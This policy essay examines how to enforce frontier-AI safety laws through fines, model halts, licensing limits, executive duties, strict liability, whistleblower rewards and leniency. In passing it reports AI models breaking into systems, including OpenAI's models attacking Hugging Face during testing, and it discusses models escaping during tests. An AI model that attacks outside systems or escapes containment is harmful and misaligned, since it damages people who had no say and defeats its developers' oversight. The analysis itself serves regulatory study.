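It is less clear that a court would multiply violations of SB 53 this way. A framework is a promise about how a company runs its laboratory, so one skipped test is not obviously a separate offense against every user. The US Constitution also forbids excessive fines. Legislators could settle much of this by counting each model, and each day it stays on sale, as a separate violation. Companies would then know the likely penalty in advance, as they must if it is to deter them.

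### Harm larger than the company

Fines and lawsuits deter a company less when the harm it could cause exceeds everything it owns. The legal economist Steven Shavell analyzed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose Brack, Tarn's rival, has assets of $2 billion, and one of its models could cause an accident costing $100 billion. A safeguard that costs $50 million a year would cut the yearly chance of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1%. It would prevent an average of $100 million of harm a year, so it is worth buying. But Brack can't lose more than $2 billion, so the safeguard saves it only $2 million a year on average, and Brack won't buy it if it considers only its own finances.

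The richest developers have far more to lose than Brack, but none could pay for the damage caused by a pandemic. A company can also put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns little. Compulsory insurance would help, but only up to the policy's limit.

A better answer is to punish the dangerous conduct before any harm occurs. Brack could never pay $100 billion for a disaster, but it could pay a $100 million fine for failing to install the safeguard, and that fine would deter the company if the state was likely enough to catch it. Shavell's argument is therefore a reason to have safety rules as well as liability for accidents.

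### Fines as prices

Becker's rule assumes that a fine adds a cost and changes nothing else. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, tested that assumption at ten Israeli day-care centers where some parents collected their children late. They counted the late parents for four weeks. Six centers then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, and the other four did not.

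Lateness rose at the centers with the fine and settled at about twice its old level. The centers dropped the fine after twelve weeks, but the parents kept coming late.

One explanation is that parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned the extra time into a service they could buy. Another is that the fine gave them information. Parents might have worried about what the center would do to people who were always late, but once the fine was introduced, they knew it would charge them $3.

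Fines don't always backfire. When a French city fined parents for the same thing, lateness fell. The city had involved parents in planning the policy and justified it by pointing to the trouble lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the family's income, and the city could exclude a child as a last resort.

A fine may displace less guilt in a corporation than in a parent, but the corporation's employees can feel a lot of guilt. An engineer who would refuse to help break a safety law may feel differently about a release if the company has budgeted $1 million for a possible penalty. When the maximum fine is low, managers also know that the worst penalty is small. New York and Illinois triple the fine for later violations, which makes repeat violations more expensive, but a company can still afford to pay $3 million for a $50 million gain.

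### Who pays, and when

Shareholders bear the cost of a company's fine, but managers decide whether to break the rule. Suppose the executive who decides whether to skip Tarn's tests owns 0.1% of the company and will get a $10 million bonus if the model comes out on time. A $900 million fine would cost that executive $900,000. With a 5.6% chance of the fine, the average loss is about $50,000, so a fine that deters Tarn as a whole doesn't deter the executive. A founder who owns 13% of the company would lose $117 million if it were fined, and so has much more reason to be careful.

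The legal scholar John Coffee pointed out in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981) that heavy fines can also hurt workers and customers. Part of a fine on OpenAI would fall on a charity, because the OpenAI Foundation owns a share of the company. Shareholders can press managers to obey the law, and boards can take back bonuses, but outsiders who can't see inside a laboratory will struggle to do either in time.

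Appeals weaken fines further. If Tarn can delay paying $900 million for six years and earns 10% a year on its money, the fine costs it about $508 million today, so the chance of punishment needed to deter Tarn rises from 5.6% to 9.8%. Courts can remove this advantage by charging enough interest, but the penalty may still be reduced on appeal. After the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, a jury ordered Exxon to pay $5 billion in punitive damages. In 2008 the Supreme Court cut that to about $508 million.

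The EU has the largest fines but may be slow to impose them. In early December 2026, more than four months after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their models' break-ins, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies to its questions. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its decision on whether to open formal proceedings could slip to January. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) then requires it to give a company at least 21 days to answer any preliminary findings. The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine, and each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years.

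Christoph sees the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, as the closest precedent. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, but imposed no fines in the first year. It fined X €120 million in December 2025, about two years after opening the case, which is long enough for a frontier model to go from the best in the world to obsolete.

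### The $5 billion Facebook penalty

In July 2019 the FTC announced that Facebook would pay $5 billion for allegedly breaking the agency's 2012 privacy order. This was about 9% of the company's 2018 revenue, three times the share that the EU's AI Act allows. The penalty still did not work, which suggests that size alone is not enough.

Facebook's shares rose slightly when news of the settlement got out. The company had already told investors to expect a cost of $3 billion to $5 billion, so the rise shows only that the news was no worse than they had feared. It doesn't support critics' conclusion that the penalty was trivial. The same caution applies to the New Mexico verdict. Meta's shares were up 5% in early after-hours trading that day, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, but the jury had awarded less than a fifth of what the state wanted.

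A better test, based on Becker's rule, compares the penalty Facebook could have expected with what it gained from the violations. Facebook's revenue from 2012 to 2018 was about $167 billion. If in 2012 it had expected a 10% chance of a $5 billion penalty, the expected cost would have been $500 million, and the violations would have been profitable if they raised revenue by a little over 0.3%, ignoring the company's other costs. In fact Facebook had no reason to expect anything like $5 billion, because the FTC's record privacy penalty at the time was the $22.5 million that Google paid in 2012. The $5 billion penalty came in 2019, so it could influence only what Facebook and other companies did afterward.

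The evidence on whether the penalty changed the company's behavior is discouraging but inconclusive. In 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of violating the new order too, an accusation Meta disputed. We can't tell from one company's record how it would have behaved without the penalty.

Two of the five FTC commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it didn't hold Mark Zuckerberg personally responsible or change how Facebook made money. The majority thought the order's other terms would change the company's behavior. Facebook had to set up an independent privacy committee on its board and pay for an outside assessor, and Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying. A false certification could expose him to civil or criminal penalties. These terms may have mattered more than the money because they put particular people at personal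 risk.

*What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) pooled the results of studies on how to deter corporate crime. Punishment alone had no consistent effect, but combinations of measures reduced offending, and regular inspections with advice or education looked promising. Many of the studies could not randomly assign companies to treatments, so regulators that used several measures may also have differed in other ways. Still, the review gives little support to a law that relies on one large fine.

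### Halting a model

An order to stop selling a model takes away what a company gained by breaking the rules. If Tarn skips a month of tests to get ahead of Brack, and the regulator immediately takes the model off sale for two months, Tarn ends up worse off than if it had waited. The order also works on a company that couldn't pay a large fine.

The EU already has this power under the European Commission's *Article 93*, and a provider that fails to comply risks a fine. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if it has initial evidence of a breach and there is a risk of serious damage. The American state laws on frontier AI contain no comparable power.

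However, halting a model by mistake could harm the hospitals and businesses that depend on it and hand the market to a rival. A short emergency order with quick court review would limit the damage. A halt does little once people have downloaded an open-weight model, and an order to stop sales wouldn't stop a model still inside the laboratory, as OpenAI's models were when they attacked Hugging Face. To cover that case, a regulator would need the power to stop a test or a training run.

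### Withdrawing permission

American regulators lack the top step of Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid for frontier AI, which is revoking a license. Illinois comes closest to having it. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. But this requires only a filing, with no test of safety, and the penalty for ignoring it is low, at $1,000 a day. The ban would matter more if a court were willing to order violators to stop.

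Officials would rarely dare to revoke a license that covered everything a developer did, but narrower permissions would be easier to withdraw. A regulator might let Tarn keep selling its existing models but suspend its permission to release new ones, or to run hacking tests, until the company fixed its controls.

The Federal Reserve took a similar step against Wells Fargo, whose employees had opened millions of accounts without customers' consent. In 2018 it barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017 until it improved its risk management, and kept the limit in place until 2025. The bank could still serve customers, but it lost business with each year of delay. An AI regulator could cap the computing power a developer may use for training. Unlike a fine, such a cap keeps costing the company money until it solves the problem.

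### Court-ordered changes and monitoring

In the second phase of New Mexico's case against Meta, a judge ruled that the company's platforms were a public nuisance. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for young people's mental health and to change how it operates for five years. Zweifel-Keegan, in *New Mexico decree treats social media as a digital superfund site*, compares this money to the cost of cleaning up pollution, whereas the jury's $375 million was a punishment for past conduct.

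The judge's instructions are specific. For example, employees must review reports of child exploitation within 48 hours, and Meta must turn off most overnight notifications for users under 18 and report publicly on its compliance twice a year. A court could give an AI developer equally specific instructions about isolating tests and stopping escaped agents.

But judges are poorly placed to run a laboratory, and a detailed order can go out of date. The New Mexico judge left some choices to the legislature, including whether to require strict age verification. Courts can appoint an independent monitor to follow the technical work and report back. A monitor who answers to the court has less to fear from the company than an auditor who wants to be rehired, even if the company pays the monitor.

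The EU can reach a similar result without a trial. If a provider of one of the most powerful models offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This is quicker than litigation, but its value depends on how precise the offer is.

### Duties on executives

A law can also put the duty on a named person. Before each release, Tarn's head of safety might have to sign a statement that the promised tests took place, with a penalty for signing a false one. The executive with the $10 million bonus would then find it harder to get a hurried release past a colleague who could lose money or go to prison for it.

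American food and drug law goes further. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined only $250 after inspectors found rats in one of the company's warehouses. The government didn't have to prove that he intended the violation, because he had the authority to prevent or correct it.

British financial regulators can punish individual senior bankers. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter of complaint. A penalty like that falls on the person who made the decision, and other chief executives could easily imagine themselves in his place.

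Personal liability has drawbacks too. A company might appoint a scapegoat with little power, or reimburse executives for their fines. A law can forbid reimbursement and put the duty on whoever has the authority to stop a release. Criminal penalties without proof of fault would be hard to justify in a field where careful people still get surprised, so it seems fairer to punish false statements and failures to take reasonable steps.

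### Strict liability and compensation

Fines usually go to the state. Illinois, for instance, puts its penalties into a fund that the attorney general's office controls. People harmed by an AI system need compensation, but none of the three state laws lets them sue over violations of that law. They can still sue under ordinary liability law, but in a negligence case they have to show that the developer was careless, which is difficult when the company holds the evidence and the field has few settled practices.

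Under strict liability, a developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if it had taken reasonable care. American courts apply this rule to blasting with explosives and other abnormally dangerous activities. Victims wouldn't have to prove what a careful developer would have done, and the developer would have reason to look for precautions that no court had thought of. It would also have to consider whether a very risky experiment was worth running.

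Developers can fairly object that strict liability might make them pay for harm they can't control, such as a criminal's misuse of a model that has thousands of legitimate uses. The case for strict liability is much stronger when a model escapes during a test, because the developer chose to run the test and the people whose computers the model attacks had no say in it.

Strict liability doesn't solve Shavell's problem, since victims can't collect more than the company has. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed a partial solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose a model causes $10 million of damage in an incident that had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion. The expected damage from the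 larger accident was $100 million, so the developer would pay $110 million in total.

Punitive damages of this kind would give developers a reason to prevent disasters that could bankrupt them. But American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, so legislators would probably have to change the law. Courts would also have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 probability, and experts for the two sides could easily disagree by a factor of a hundred.

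### Finding the breaches

Doubling the chance of punishment deters a calculating company as much as doubling the fine. To deter Tarn from taking its $50 million, the state needs a fine of $2.5 billion if the chance of punishment is 2%, but only $500 million if it is 10%. Better detection therefore lets the state set smaller fines, which are easier for a company to pay and for a court to uphold.

Incident reports are the easiest source of information to obtain, but a company that reports an incident may be giving evidence against itself. Outsiders also can't easily check the reports. Illinois exempts the reports from its freedom of information law, and the public will get only anonymized summaries, the first due by January 2029.

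Employees often know about a breach before officials do. California lets protected employees sue a developer that retaliates against them and ask a court for a quick order to stop it, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). But the protection covers only people whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices that a safeguard is switched off would have to rely on more general whistleblower laws.

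Protection may not be enough for someone who could lose a career and valuable shares. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when their information leads to penalties of more than $1 million. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) found that, among the frauds they studied at large American companies, employees exposed 41% of those in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of what the government recovers, and 14% of those in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in other ways, so these rewards may not explain the whole gap.

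SB 53 offers whistleblowers no rewards, and its maximum penalty of $1 million is too low to make rewards a strong incentive. An employee who received 30% of it would get $300,000, which may be less than a year's pay at a leading developer. The same share of a $900 million fine would be $270 million, far more than anyone needs to be persuaded to report, so a law with large fines could cap the reward. Rewards might also tempt employees to bypass internal channels or make weak accusations, though the SEC's rule discourages weak accusations by paying only when a penalty follows.

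Inspections find problems that nobody has reported. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) studied workplaces that California's workplace-safety agency had chosen at random for inspection. Injuries fell by 9.4% at these workplaces compared with similar ones that were not inspected, with no sign of lost jobs or sales. Random selection makes this better evidence than most studies of enforcement offer, but the result may apply less well to AI, because inspectors often won't be able to recognize a dangerous system the way a safety inspector recognizes a dangerous machine.

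The EU has strong inspection powers on paper but few people to use them. When the Commission evaluates a model, it can demand the same access that the company's employees have and make the company switch off logging so that nobody there can watch what the evaluators do. But Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

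### Punishment and concealment

Harsh penalties may lead companies to hide incidents, and a regulator that hears about fewer accidents will learn less about preventing them. California's law has this problem even though its maximum penalty is low. Suppose Tarn has an incident it must report, and the report would reveal a breach of its framework. If Tarn reports, it could owe $1 million for the breach. If it stays quiet and the state finds out, it could owe $2 million, half for the breach and half for the missing report. Staying quiet therefore carries a lower expected fine if the chance of discovery is below 50%. In New York, the total could be $4 million if a court treated the missing report as a later violation, and staying quiet would carry a lower expected fine only if the chance of discovery was below 25%.

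Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Cooley warns developers that the audits Illinois requires could become "roadmaps for regulators", and advises them to review the role of legal privilege, which can keep communications with lawyers out of court. A cautious company might stop its engineers from writing down their worries, which would harm safety even if no regulator asked for the documents.

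The usual reply is to reduce penalties for companies that promptly disclose their violations. In the United States, the first member of a price-fixing cartel to confess can escape criminal prosecution if it meets certain conditions. Nathan Miller found in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) that after the Justice Department made this offer more generous in 1993, it discovered more cartels at first and then fewer than before. We would expect this pattern if leniency first exposed existing cartels and then discouraged new ones. But cartel members confess partly because they fear that another member will do so first. An AI developer usually has no partner in the offense, so the threat of being reported has to come from employees, auditors or victims.

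Aviation is a closer comparison. Pilots can report their mistakes to a confidential system that NASA runs, and if they report within ten days, the FAA normally won't punish them for an accidental violation unless it involved a crime or an accident. Pilots therefore tell investigators about near misses that no inspector would have seen. An AI regulator most needs to hear about this kind of event, because it can't wait for a catastrophe to learn from.

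The discount has to be large enough to make reporting cheaper than silence. If Tarn would owe $900 million for a hidden breach and thinks the chance of discovery is 20%, silence costs it $180 million on average, so the penalty after a prompt report would have to be lower than that. The penalty should still exceed the $50 million that Tarn gained, or Tarn could break the rule, report itself and keep a profit. Tarn should also have to compensate victims, since their losses are the same whether or not it reported the breach.

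If the court in California's suit against OpenAI gives the company no credit for disclosing the Hugging Face attack, other developers may disclose less about future incidents. But OpenAI deserves only limited credit, because it learned of the attack from the victim. A leniency rule should reserve its largest penalty reduction for a company that reports something nobody else had noticed.
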